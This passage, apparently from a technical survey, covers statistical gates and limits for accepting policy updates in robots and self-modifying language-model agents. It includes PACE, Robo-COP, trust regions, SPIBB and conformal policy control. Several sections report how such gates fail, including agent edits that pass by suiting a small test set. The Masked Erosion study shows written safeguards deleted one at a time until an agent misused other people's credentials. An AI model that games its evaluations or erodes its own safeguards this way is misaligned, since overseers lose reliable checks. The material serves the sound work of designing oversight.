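Here $n$ is the number of episodes and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of error. The algorithm lowers every weighted return above a cap $c$ to $c$, and $\bar X_c$ and $\hat\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of these capped returns. Lowering large values can only make the estimate more pessimistic, so the bound stays valid. A higher cap preserves more information but increases the last term. With 1,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, that term is 0.009 for a cap of 1. For a cap of 100 it is 0.86, nearly the whole range of possible returns.

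The candidate passes if the bound reaches a level that the user chose in advance, such as the incumbent's known return. Otherwise, the algorithm proposes no new policy. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recordings to pick one candidate and the other four fifths to test it once, because testing two candidates on the same data and accepting either if it passes could double the error rate.

The bound is very conservative. It was allowed to be wrong 5% of the time, but it was never wrong in 100,000 simulated trials on skewed data. A bootstrap's error rate stayed close to the permitted 5%, but its guarantee is only approximate.

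Long episodes are a much bigger problem, because the importance weight is a product with one factor for every step. Suppose the robot chooses between two actions at each step, and the old policy picks them with equal probability while the new one picks them 60% and 40% of the time. Each factor is either 1.2 or 0.8, with a mean square of 1.04, so the variance of the weight after $T$ steps is $1.04^T - 1$.

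| Steps per episode | Variance of the weight | Episodes for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 48 |
| 100 | 50 | 4,950 |
| 600 | 17 billion | 1.7 trillion |

The walking robot would need about 630,000 years to record 1.7 trillion episodes. Most of them would add almost nothing to the estimate, since a typical 600-step episode has a weight of about five millionths, while a few very rare ones have huge weights. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that under mild assumptions the variance of this plain estimator grows exponentially with episode length, at a rate that depends on how much the policies differ. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) adds that this exponential growth can occur even when the recordings contain enough information to evaluate the policy by other means.

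The method therefore suits short episodes or very small changes. Thomas and colleagues tried it on a grid world, a simulated car on a hill and real digital marketing data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) avoids the exponential growth by keeping the old policy's behaviour wherever data are scarce. The next section covers this kind of restriction. Otherwise, the candidate has to be tested by running it.

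### AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule

In a board game, running the candidate takes only computing time. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, learned from games against itself. Each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass about 2% of the time by luck, and one with a true win rate of 52% would pass about 11%.

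This strictness did limited harm because the gate only decided which network played the training games. Learning continued from the latest weights even after a rejection, so small gains could add up until a later network passed. The same approach would greatly reduce testing for the walking robot. If each update adds half a point, confirming a single update with 80% probability takes about 4,900 episodes per policy. After twenty updates the gain is 10 points, and 13 episodes per policy are enough. But the incumbent collects all the data in the meantime, so the critic is trained on few examples of what the new policy would do, and critics tend to overestimate the value of untried actions.

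DeepMind dropped the test in AlphaZero, the successor it announced later in 2017. AlphaZero always used its latest network to play the training games, and it still became stronger than AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind changed other things too, so we can't tell whether the test had slowed learning. But AlphaZero shows that a learner can be very successful without such a test, at least where a bad network only loses simulated games.

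### Why "keep it if the score rose" accumulates errors

Many systems use a simpler gate, often called greedy acceptance, that accepts any candidate with a higher measured score than the incumbent. Suppose every candidate for the walking robot is 1 point worse than the incumbent. If each policy runs 20 fresh episodes, the candidate will score higher 38% of the time. After testing 100 candidates, the robot will have accepted about 38 and lost about 38 points, even though each accepted candidate scored higher in its test. A gate that requires a 5.2-point lead would accept two or three.

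ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, examined this problem in language-model agents that rewrite their own instructions. These agents typically reuse one small set of test questions for every decision, so an edit can also pass because it happens to suit those questions. The proposed remedy is a test in the form of a bet. The incumbent and the candidate answer the same questions, and the test ignores every question that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of $E = 1$ and updates it after each remaining question:

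$$E \leftarrow E\,\bigl(1 + \lambda(2w - 1)\bigr),$$

where $w$ is 1 if only the candidate was right and 0 if only the incumbent was. The candidate passes once $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error.

PACE uses a bet of $\lambda = 0.5$ and an error level of $\alpha = 0.05$, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the candidate passes when its stake reaches $1/\alpha = 20$. A candidate with no losses needs eight wins, since $1.5^7 \approx 17.1$ and $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. With one loss it needs ten wins, and with three losses it needs thirteen.

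If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, wins are at most as likely as losses, so the bet is at best fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a fair bet ever multiplies the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. Because this bound covers the whole run of questions, the engineer can check the result after each one and stop as soon as the answer is clear. An ordinary test loses its guarantee when the results are checked repeatedly. However, the betting test needs somewhat more evidence than a one-off test. A one-off test planned for five such questions could accept the candidate after five straight wins, which happen by luck only 3% of the time.

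The size of the bet also limits which improvements can pass. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the questions on which the two differ. A candidate that wins 60% of them is better, but will usually fail however many questions it answers. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it would need about 150 such questions to pass.

ZayxShawn tested the gate on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics. The tests used 40 questions to decide which edits to accept and 120 fresh ones to check the results. In one experiment, the starting instructions contained a harmful line that the agent could remove. Greedy acceptance kept 3 to 3.4 edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve accuracy on the fresh questions. PACE kept only the one real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. Accuracy rose by 57 points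 under both rules for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, it rose by 74 points with PACE and 54 with greedy acceptance. This gap could be due to chance, because the greedy results varied widely across five runs.

In a harder test, no large improvement was available and the answers had added randomness. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, most of them useless, and the smallest model lost about 5 points of accuracy. PACE kept fewer than one edit per run, and accuracy hardly changed.

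An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in these main comparisons, so the results support significance testing more than betting. PACE also missed part of a smaller improvement, gaining 14 points while greedy acceptance gained 18. All these results come from editing prompts for small models from one family, with three to five runs per setting.

Robot evaluations need a version of the test that handles graded scores, since a robot that completes 90% of a task has done better than one that never moves. The method in *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the stake by $1 + \xi(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$ after each pair of trials, where the scores $r$ lie between 0 and 1, and adjusts the bet $\xi$ using the trials so far. On large sets of robot evaluations, most of them from real hardware, it needed up to 70%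 fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests.

PACE limits the chance of error in each decision, but not over a whole run. If 100 useless candidates are tested at a 5% error level, up to five can be expected to pass. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the error limit over $k$ rounds in the 2015 work on importance weighting from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. A robot that updates every six minutes completes 20 rounds in two hours.

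### Certifying that an old skill has survived

A gate can limit the error over a whole run by allowing less error at each successive test. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, allow

$$\alpha_t = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

at attempt $t$. With $\delta = 0.05$, this is 3.0% for the first attempt, 0.8% for the second and 0.3% for the third, and the sum never exceeds 5% however long the run lasts.

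One gate checks a policy that learns tasks one after another. A candidate policy must raise the success rate on the current task by at least 5 percentage points and must not lower it on any protected earlier task by more than 5 points. The candidate and a stored reference policy start from the same situations, and the difference in success between each pair of episodes is +1, 0 or −1.

Now suppose an update leaves an old skill completely unchanged, so every difference is 0. A common confidence interval, based on Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the number of pairs and the fact that differences lie between −1 and +1. With three comparisons to make, it needs

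$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(2m/\alpha_t)}{\epsilon^2} = \frac{2\ln(6/0.0304)}{0.05^2} \approx 4{,}229$$

pairs per comparison, where $m$ is the number of comparisons and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated loss. That makes 25,374 episodes in all, or three and a half days for the walking robot, to establish mainly that nothing has changed.

Ma and Wu's alternative counts how often the two policies disagree. If the candidate failed where the reference succeeded in 5% of situations, the chance of seeing no such case in 117 pairs would be $0.95^{117}$, or about 0.25%. This meets the same error limit, so 117 pairs are enough to certify the unchanged skill. The three comparisons take 702 episodes, or 2 hours and 20 minutes, although proving an improvement on the current task can take longer. The number of pairs needed per comparison also grows with the number of tasks and attempts. With ten comparisons at the eighth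 attempt, each needs 222 pairs, compared with 8,519 using the older interval.

In a simulation, Ma and Wu gave each gate the same 256 rounds of proposed updates. In 233 rounds, at least one candidate met the requirements. With 2,000 test episodes per round, the gate based on disagreements admitted 81 updates and the Hoeffding gate admitted none. With 20,000 episodes, the first admitted 229 and the second still admitted none. Neither gate admitted an update that broke the rules, so counting only harmful updates would have made them look equally good.

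The next experiment let each gate's decisions affect later learning, again with 2,000 test episodes per update.

| Learner | Updates adopted | Final success on ten tasks | Average loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updates | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| New task only, no gate | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
| New and old tasks together, no gate | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Hoeffding gate | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points |
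| Gate based on disagreements | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 points |

The best ungated learner used *replay*, mixing stored demonstrations of old tasks into its training. About 6% of its updates broke the gate's rules, all because they gained too little on the new task. None damaged an old task. The better gate failed to adopt an acceptable update in 60% of the rounds where one was available. It also used nearly 16,000 test episodes per run, while the replay learner used none. On a real robot, the replay learner could use the time spent on those tests to practise.

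This result is strong evidence against gates, but it comes from a very simple problem. A simulated pusher makes one movement per episode, the learner is given the task's identity, and each task has its own adjustable number, so a new task is easy to learn without disturbing old ones. Ma and Wu warn that updates to a large shared network may cause far more disagreements. Testing would then take more work, and replay might protect old skills less completely.

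They also found that a gate that always compares new policies with the original can miss a large drop in performance. If success on a task rises from 30% to 90% and then drops to 26%, the final policy is still within 5 points of the original. Their gate therefore replaces the stored reference for a task when the new policy does at least as well in a test.

Screening candidates in a learned simulator takes fewer resources but can give badly wrong results. In a separate test, Ma and Wu fitted a straight-line model to a pusher whose real response was curved, then searched the model for the best action. After 256 tries, predicted success exceeded true success by about 41 points. Drawing fresh test cases from the same model did not help, because the error was in the model.

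### Evidence that gates help

Real robot policies are harder to update safely than the simulated pusher's. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Robo-COP, a system in which a language model directs a robot arm. For each part of a job, the model can call a scripted movement or a learned policy that turns camera images and an instruction into actions. Successful movements become training data for the policy, and a controller, also a language model, decides when there is enough data to train on.

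Robo-COP then tests the new policy while the robot keeps working. The candidate goes first on the skills it trained for, and the incumbent or a scripted movement takes over if it fails. To pass, it has to meet three conditions:

- Overall task success stays within a set margin of the incumbent's recent rate.
- Skills gained through earlier updates do not get noticeably worse.
- A language model that reviews the records confirms that the target skills work.

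A clear failure can end the test early, but the gate accepts a candidate only after the full test period.

The gate rejected 5 of 12 candidates. Across ten simulated tasks with 50 test episodes each, Robo-COP succeeded 73.8% of the time. A version that trained on a fixed schedule and adopted every update succeeded 65.8% of the time, hardly better than the 64.8% of a system that never updated. The 8-point advantage can't be credited to the gate alone, because the fixed-schedule version also lacked the controller that decides when to train. Better evidence for the gate comes from the four tasks on which it rejected the first candidate. On three of them, the version that adopted every update had a lower success rate than the system that never updated.

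The tests did not seem to disrupt the robot's work. During the 100 learning episodes per task, which included the trials of rejected candidates, Robo-COP succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the system with a frozen policy.

Zhang and colleagues also tried three tasks on a real robot arm, with 20 final tests each. On one task, Robo-COP adopted an update and succeeded in 70% of tests, against 35% without updates. If the update had made no difference, a gain at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. On another, it rejected the candidate update and succeeded in 40% of tests, the same as without updates. On the third, it chose not to train and again scored 40%, while a forced, untested update scored 20%. This last difference is weaker evidence, because one at least as large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

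Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scale and Selection*, studied a simpler gate. A coding agent controlled a simulated robot arm, and a second agent revised its instructions, tools and control rules without changing any neural network. The revised version replaced the current one only if it succeeded on more of the same fixed test cases. Without this rule, scores fell at every test size. With 100 cases, success rose from 42% to 47%, then fell to 38% after ten rounds.

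With the rule, the outcome depended heavily on the number of cases. The starting version succeeded on 51% of unfamiliar tasks.

| Test cases per round | Success on those cases, start to end | Success on unfamiliar tasks after 30 rounds | Challengers promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% to 40% | 47% | 1 |
| 10 | 30% to 70% | 54% | 3 |
| 20 | 40% to 55% | 51% | 2 |
| 100 | 41% to 60% | 67% | 8 |

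Only the largest test produced a clear gain. With ten cases, the measured score more than doubled, but most of the improvement applied only to those cases. With five cases, the final version did slightly worse than the original on unfamiliar tasks.

The champion-challenger rule is also a form of greedy acceptance, and two differences may explain why it succeeded despite the PACE results. A score from 100 cases is much less noisy than one from 40. The champion also keeps its old score, so if that score was high by luck, as can happen with a checkpoint in TD7, the next useless challenger is unlikely to beat it. But each setting had only one run, and the gate's choices were far from perfect. Across 20 revised versions that Wei and colleagues tested on unfamiliar tasks, promoted ones averaged 54.0% and rejected ones 50.9%.

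### What it costs to reject good updates

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) reports a case in which gates did worse than no gate. It compares rules for choosing among eight checkpoints from one training run of a robot policy that kept improving. Each rule used half of the ten tasks to choose a checkpoint, and the other half provided the final score. Taking the last checkpoint gave 60.0% success, and a betting test like the one in PACE gave 53.9%. A rule that required a 12-point gain had the lowest success, 50.0%, even though it made only about one false promotion per thousand runs.

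Part of the problem was that different checkpoints did best on the two halves of the tasks, and more testing on the wrong half could not fix that. Yu also notes that taking the last checkpoint works best when a run improves steadily, and that the result would probably reverse for a run that got worse near the end.

The walking robot's expected return depends heavily on the quality of the proposed updates. The table shows the expected change in return after 100 proposed updates, assuming that each update changes the robot's mean return by exactly 1 point, up or down, and that the gate runs 20 fresh episodes per policy.

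| Share of updates that help | Accept everything | Accept any higher score | Require a 5.2-point lead | Reject only a 5.2-point deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −80 | −28 | −1 | −72 |
| 50% | 0 | +12 | +3 | +3 |
| 90% | +80 | +52 | +8 | +79 |

The strict gate is by far the best when most updates do harm. The experiments of Wei and colleagues resemble this case, since 22 of 30 challengers in the largest run failed to beat the champion. When most updates help, the strict gate discards nearly all the progress, much as the Hoeffding gate did in Ma and Wu's simulation. Greedy acceptance does best in the middle row, despite its errors. An engineer should therefore find out how often updates help before choosing a gate, for instance by thoroughly testing a sample of past updates.

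The lenient gate in the last column is of little use in the first row only because every loss in this example is small. If an update lowered performance by 20 points, the gate would almost always stop it. This is probably the best of the four rules for a learner that usually improves and occasionally collapses. It needs a second check because it will let through losses of a point at a time. Comparing the current policy every few hours with an older reference, as *Ctrl-Z* does with its stored checkpoints, would catch these losses once they add up.

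A better test can also reject fewer good updates. Yu simulated a policy that was 8 points better than the incumbent, with the noise level of real evaluations. A rule that required a 12-point gain in one batch of 100 episodes accepted it 31% of the time. Two tests that could stop at any point accepted it 61% and 86% of the time and made fewer false promotions, but they needed 700 to 920 episodes on average. Repeatedly checking an ordinary paired test until it passed raised false promotions to 16%.

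Paired tests on a robot are also difficult because starting two episodes the same way does not guarantee the same outcome. When Yu repeated 100 simulated episodes with the same weights and starting situations, 22 changed from success to failure or the reverse. Even a policy compared with itself will therefore produce disagreements, so Ma and Wu's figure of 117 pairs would be too low.

### Regressions hidden by an average gain

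An update with a positive $\Delta$ can also make the controller worse in some conditions. Suppose the walking robot spends 90% of its episodes on flat floors and 10% on ramps. An update that raises the return by 20 points on flat floors and lowers it by 60 on ramps still increases the average by 12. A gate that checks only the average will accept the update, and the robot will start falling on ramps.

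*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such trade-offs occur in language-model agents that write new rules for themselves after a failure. Its gate tests each new rule by replaying up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions that went well on at least some measures. Each measure is scored from 0 to 1, and a rule passes if it raises the target measure by at least 0.05 on one of the failures and lowers no measure by 0.05 or more on any replayed case.

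Replay results led the gate to reject 383 rules. Of these, 211 (55%) improved the failure they were written to fix but harmed protected behaviour. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211.

Some of these rejections were probably false alarms. The agents behave somewhat randomly, and Tayebati and colleagues did not measure whether a second replay would give the same result. Requiring every check to pass also adds false alarms, just as repeated alarm tests do. With ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the gate will reject a harmless update 40% of the time. Keeping the overall rate at 5% requires a rate of about 0.5% per check, which takes more episodes. Engineers therefore have to choose a short list of skills that the robot must not lose and test those thoroughly, knowing that the gate will not detect damage to anything else.

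Even a thorough check can miss damage that builds up over several accepted updates. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave an agent four overlapping written safeguards against using other people's login details. Deleting one had almost no visible effect because the others still prevented the harm. In one run, a gate that checked every harm-related task in its test batch accepted three deletions in a row. The agent then misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with its original language model and in 57.5% with a weaker one. Larger tests could make this worse because they were better at detecting the small gain in task success from dropping a safeguard. Switching off the safeguards one at a time during testing exposed the loss.

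The same thing could happen on a robot with a fallback controller. If the fallback stays active during the gate's test episodes, a policy that has stopped avoiding falls may still finish every episode. Robo-COP deals with this by judging the candidate's own attempts at each skill separately from the success of the whole task. For the walking robot, a gate could count each takeover by the fallback as a failure of the candidate, even if the robot stays upright.

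## Limiting how far an update departs from a trusted policy

A new policy needs less testing if it behaves almost like one the engineer already trusts. Suppose the walking robot's policy chooses its actions partly at random, and an update changes the probabilities so little that the old and new policies would choose different actions in at most 0.1% of steps. The chance that they never differ over a full 600-step episode is at least $0.999^{600}$, or 55%. In those episodes the robot does what it would have done before, so the old test results still apply. If the policies differ in 1% of steps, that chance drops to 0.2%.

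### The policy-improvement bound

A small change to a policy can still do harm if it leads the robot into situations the policy handles badly. Sham Kakade and John Langford derived a bound on this harm in 2002, and *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended it to most policies used in practice.

The bound uses the *advantage* of an action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better the action is than the old policy's average in the same situation. Write $J_\gamma$ for the mean return with later rewards discounted. Then

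$$J_\gamma(\text{new}) = J_\gamma(\text{old}) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

This is exact, but it averages over situations the new policy would reach, and the engineer has recordings only of the old policy. The practical estimate, $L(\text{new})$, instead averages over the situations the old policy reached. Its error depends on how different the two policies are.

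Kakade and Langford's method, conservative policy iteration, keeps them similar by mixing. It works out an ambitious policy $\pi'$ but follows it only with probability $\alpha$ at each step, and otherwise follows the old policy. The result satisfies

$$J_\gamma(\text{new}) \ge L(\text{new}) - \frac{2\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest average advantage of $\pi'$ in any situation. The estimated gain grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the penalty in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step in a good direction always helps.

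Neural networks are hard to mix in this way. Schulman and colleagues therefore proved a version for any two policies that choose actions at random. In it, $\alpha$ is the largest difference between the policies in any situation, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities. The constant doubles, and $\epsilon$ becomes the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action anywhere. Since $\alpha^2$ never exceeds the largest KL divergence in any situation, this gives

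$$J_\gamma(\text{new}) \ge L(\text{new}) - C\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}, \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For an unchanged policy, the right-hand side equals the old return. Any update that raises it must therefore improve the true return.

With a discount factor of 0.99, $C = 4 \times 0.99 / 0.01^2 \times \epsilon = 39{,}600\,\epsilon$. Suppose the walking robot's usual actions have advantages of −0.5 to +0.5, but in some rare situation an action that causes a fall has an advantage of −50. Then $\epsilon$ is 50. Moving a share $\alpha$ of the probability from the worst ordinary actions to the best gains at most $\alpha$ per step, or $100\alpha$ in discounted total. The penalty is $39{,}600 \times 50 \times \alpha^2$, or about 2 million times $\alpha^2$. The bound guarantees an improvement only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.00005, so the new policy may act differently in one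 step out of 20,000, or about once every seven minutes of walking.

### Why practical algorithms drop the guarantee

Schulman and colleagues observe that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Instead, their algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), maximises $L$ while keeping the *average* KL divergence over visited situations below a limit $\delta$. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, adds that no single penalty strength works well across problems, or even throughout one training run.

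An average is much easier to measure than a maximum, but it can hide a large change in a rare situation. A limit of 0.01 on the average allows a divergence of 5 in one situation out of 500, and that situation might well be catching a toe. TRPO also estimates advantages from samples, whereas the proof assumes exact values.

Later work recovered a weaker guarantee. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a bound that uses the average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) applied such a bound to trust-region steps in general. One step can lower the discounted return by at most

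$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the size of the new policy's largest average advantage in any situation. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the whole discounted return is at most 100, so the bound excludes nothing unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.07.

TRPO usually improved steadily on simulated swimming, hopping and walking, with little tuning. Trust regions are therefore a sensible precaution, though experiments support them more than the theorem does. PPO is looser still. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that its clipping defines no formal trust region, and that an update can end up arbitrarily far outside the intended one. The 2015 bound remains a common starting point. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*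 (2026) uses it to train language models and, like TRPO, replaces the worst-case penalty with a limit on the average divergence.

These algorithms also measure each change from the latest policy, so small changes can still add up. Evidence about a tested policy applies to an updated policy only if the update limit covers the total distance between the two.

### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

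Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), by Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, learns from recordings of a fixed reference policy called the *baseline*. It counts how often the baseline tried each action in each situation. If an action has fewer than $N$ tries in a situation, the new policy must choose it there with the same probability as the baseline does. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those tried at least $N$ times.

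Suppose the walking robot met one situation 30 times and could take a short, medium or long stride. With $N = 8$, the robot has tried the long stride too few times.

| Stride | Tries | Estimated value | Baseline | Highest estimate wins | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 15 | 10 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 9 | 12 | 30% | 0% | 80% |
| Long | 6 | 30 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

Ordinary learning would always take the long stride because of six lucky tries. If the long stride's true value is 4, that choice lowers the average value from 9.4 to 4, while SPIBB raises it from 9.4 to 10.4. SPIBB's 1-point gain doesn't depend on the long stride's value, because its policy and the trusted policy choose that stride equally often. The gain depends on the other two estimates being roughly right, which is why those actions need enough tries.

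A looser variant can reduce the use of a rarely tried action but not increase it. If the long stride's estimated value were 5, this variant would drop it and always choose the medium stride. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes the strict version as proven safe. The looser one has no such proof, but it was safer and received more reward in most of the experiments.

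The strict version's guarantee applies to problems with a finite number of situations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's discounted return falls short of the baseline's by no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{estimated gain}.$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. Improvement is guaranteed only if the estimated gain exceeds the first term.

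That term is very large for realistic values of $N$. The main experiment used a grid of 25 squares with 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With $N = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the term is about 128, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. *More for Less* (2023), which seeks stronger guarantees for such methods, rearranges the formula to give the $N$ needed for a chosen maximum loss. If any estimated gain is ignored, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 on this grid would require about 33 million tries of each action in each square.

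The experiments are therefore better evidence for SPIBB than its guarantee is. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* repeated the grid experiment with 100,000 random sets of recordings and looked at the worst 1% of results. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, even with many recordings, because the baseline had tried some actions only once or twice. The SPIBB policies performed at least as well as the baseline except when both $N$ and the number of recordings were very small.

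A neural-network version of SPIBB controlled a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrusts. Ordinary deep Q-learning did worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB improved the average with $N$ as low as 1, and improved the worst tenth of runs once $N$ reached 8. Because a helicopter never returns to exactly the same position and speed, this version counted nearby situations as partial repeats. An engineer would also have to define "nearby" for the walking robot, and too broad a definition could count six tries of a stride on a dry floor as experience on a wet one.

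Staying close to the baseline is also less useful when the baseline is bad. On randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, ordinary learning was safer and performed better on average. SPIBB was too cautious on these problems when it had few recordings.

### Using safe data to set the limit

Trust regions and SPIBB both require the engineer to choose a number, $\delta$ or $N$, that is not directly tied to an acceptable accident rate. In *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), the engineer instead sets the highest tolerable accident rate, $\alpha$, and the method uses recordings of a safe policy to determine how far a new policy may depart from the safe one.

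The method caps how much more often the new policy may choose an action. For a safe policy $\pi_0$, an optimised policy $\pi_t$ and a cap $\beta$, the robot uses

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid s) \propto \min\bigl(\pi_t(a \mid s),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid s)\bigr),$$

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A very small $\beta$ reproduces the safe policy and a large one reproduces the optimised policy.

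Suppose the safe policy takes short strides 50% of the time, medium strides 30% and long strides 20%, while the optimised policy would take them 10%, 20% and 70% of the time. In 200 recorded strides, the safe policy stumbled on 2 of 100 short strides, 3 of 60 medium ones and 8 of 40 long ones.

| Cap $\beta$ | Short | Medium | Long | Cautious estimate of stumbles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 7.0% |
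| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 14% | 29% | 57% | 14.4% |
| 3.5 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 16.7% |

The last column uses importance weights, as in the earlier method of Thomas and colleagues. With $\beta = 1$, the robot takes long strides twice as often as in the recordings, so each recorded long stride counts double. The weighted stumble count is 20.8 out of 200. To be cautious, the method adds one imaginary stride that ends in a stumble and has the largest weight, 2. This gives 22.8 out of 202, or 11.3%.

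The search starts with the smallest cap and raises it until the estimate exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 12%, it stops at a cap of about 1.18, which allows 44% long strides. The method accepts a cap only if every smaller cap also passes, and its proof accounts for choosing the cap from the same data. Testing many caps and keeping the largest one that passed would favour caps whose estimates were too low by chance, much as picking the best of several checkpoints favours those that scored well by chance.

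The robot can follow the capped policy without retraining a network. It draws a stride from the optimised policy, always accepts a short or medium one, accepts a long one about a third of the time, and draws again whenever it rejects one. A test that can only accept or reject a whole policy, such as that of Thomas and colleagues, would have to reject the optimised policy.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

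$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ is the average relative change in the chosen cap when a single recording is replaced. In the example, $B$ is 1. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.02, the guaranteed stumble rate would be 13.8% instead of 12%. This is an average over situations and sets of recordings, so the robot could stumble far more often in one particular situation. The proof also assumes that the safe policy really does meet the tolerance and that situations keep arising in the same proportions. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the working version approximates them, and the theorem does not strictly cover the approximation.

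Three experiments tested the approach, and a fourth, on medical questions, tested a related method that filters claims rather than controlling a policy. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic test that imitates biomolecule design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. Capping the policy kept violations near the chosen level, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because fewer trials were wasted. Another experiment involved choosing which records to learn from in three data sets, with a tolerance of 20%. Violations stayed within that tolerance while prediction errors fell. In a two-dimensional search problem with a tolerance of 40%, the capped method stayed well below the limit, while the standard method exceeded it at all three settings tried.

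None of these experiments controlled a moving machine. One data set describes a robot arm, but the learner only picked rows from it. The lack of a moving machine matters because a long stride changes the robot's next situation, whereas proposing a molecule does not change which molecules the model can propose later. An engineer could treat a whole episode as one action, but its weight would then be a product of 600 factors and would grow exponentially, as described in the previous section. A robot also cannot reject an episode and draw another after it has already fallen. The method therefore seems best suited to single decisions, such as choosing a gait before each walk.

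### Checking the distance between weights

An engineer can also limit the change in the network's weights, which requires no estimate of action probabilities. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes a check for a controller that steers a robot past obstacles. Someone first verifies a controller with weights $\theta_0$ on a fixed list of starting points and goals, and records the *margin* $m$, the closest it ever came to an obstacle. The check also needs a *Lipschitz constant* $L$. If the weights change by a distance $d$, no point on the robot's path may move by more than $L \times d$. It accepts new weights $\theta$ if

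$$\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert < r = \frac{m}{L}.$$

The path moves by less than $L \times r = m$, and the nearest obstacle was at least $m$ away, so the robot cannot hit anything on the listed routes.

In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), a simulated robot had a margin of 0.326 and an estimated $L$ of 44.57, which gives a radius of $r = 0.326/44.57 = 0.0073$. If all 240 weights changed equally, each could move by less than 0.0005. The check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a full simulation. In one run it accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe. But Scrivens had deliberately made the changes small enough to fit inside the radius, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well.

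To move further, the method improves the controller within the radius, fully verifies the best result, and draws a new radius around it. On Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that has to reach a target, ten rounds raised the average reward by 4.31 across five runs, with no false acceptances. A controller only needed an average reward of at least −20 to count as safe. In the run reported in detail, the average reward was already −11.9 in the first round and rose to −8.7 by the tenth, so each improvement moved the controller further from the limit.

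In a harder version with obstacles, rewards rose by 3.21 on average, but one of the five runs accepted six unsafe controllers in 400 checks. This could not have happened if $m$ and $L$ had been correct. The experiments estimated $L$ by trying random changes to the weights and multiplying the largest effect by 2.5, but random changes can miss the worst direction. The radius also shrank from 0.084 to 0.005 in the run reported in detail, as the arm moved closer to the obstacles to earn better rewards.

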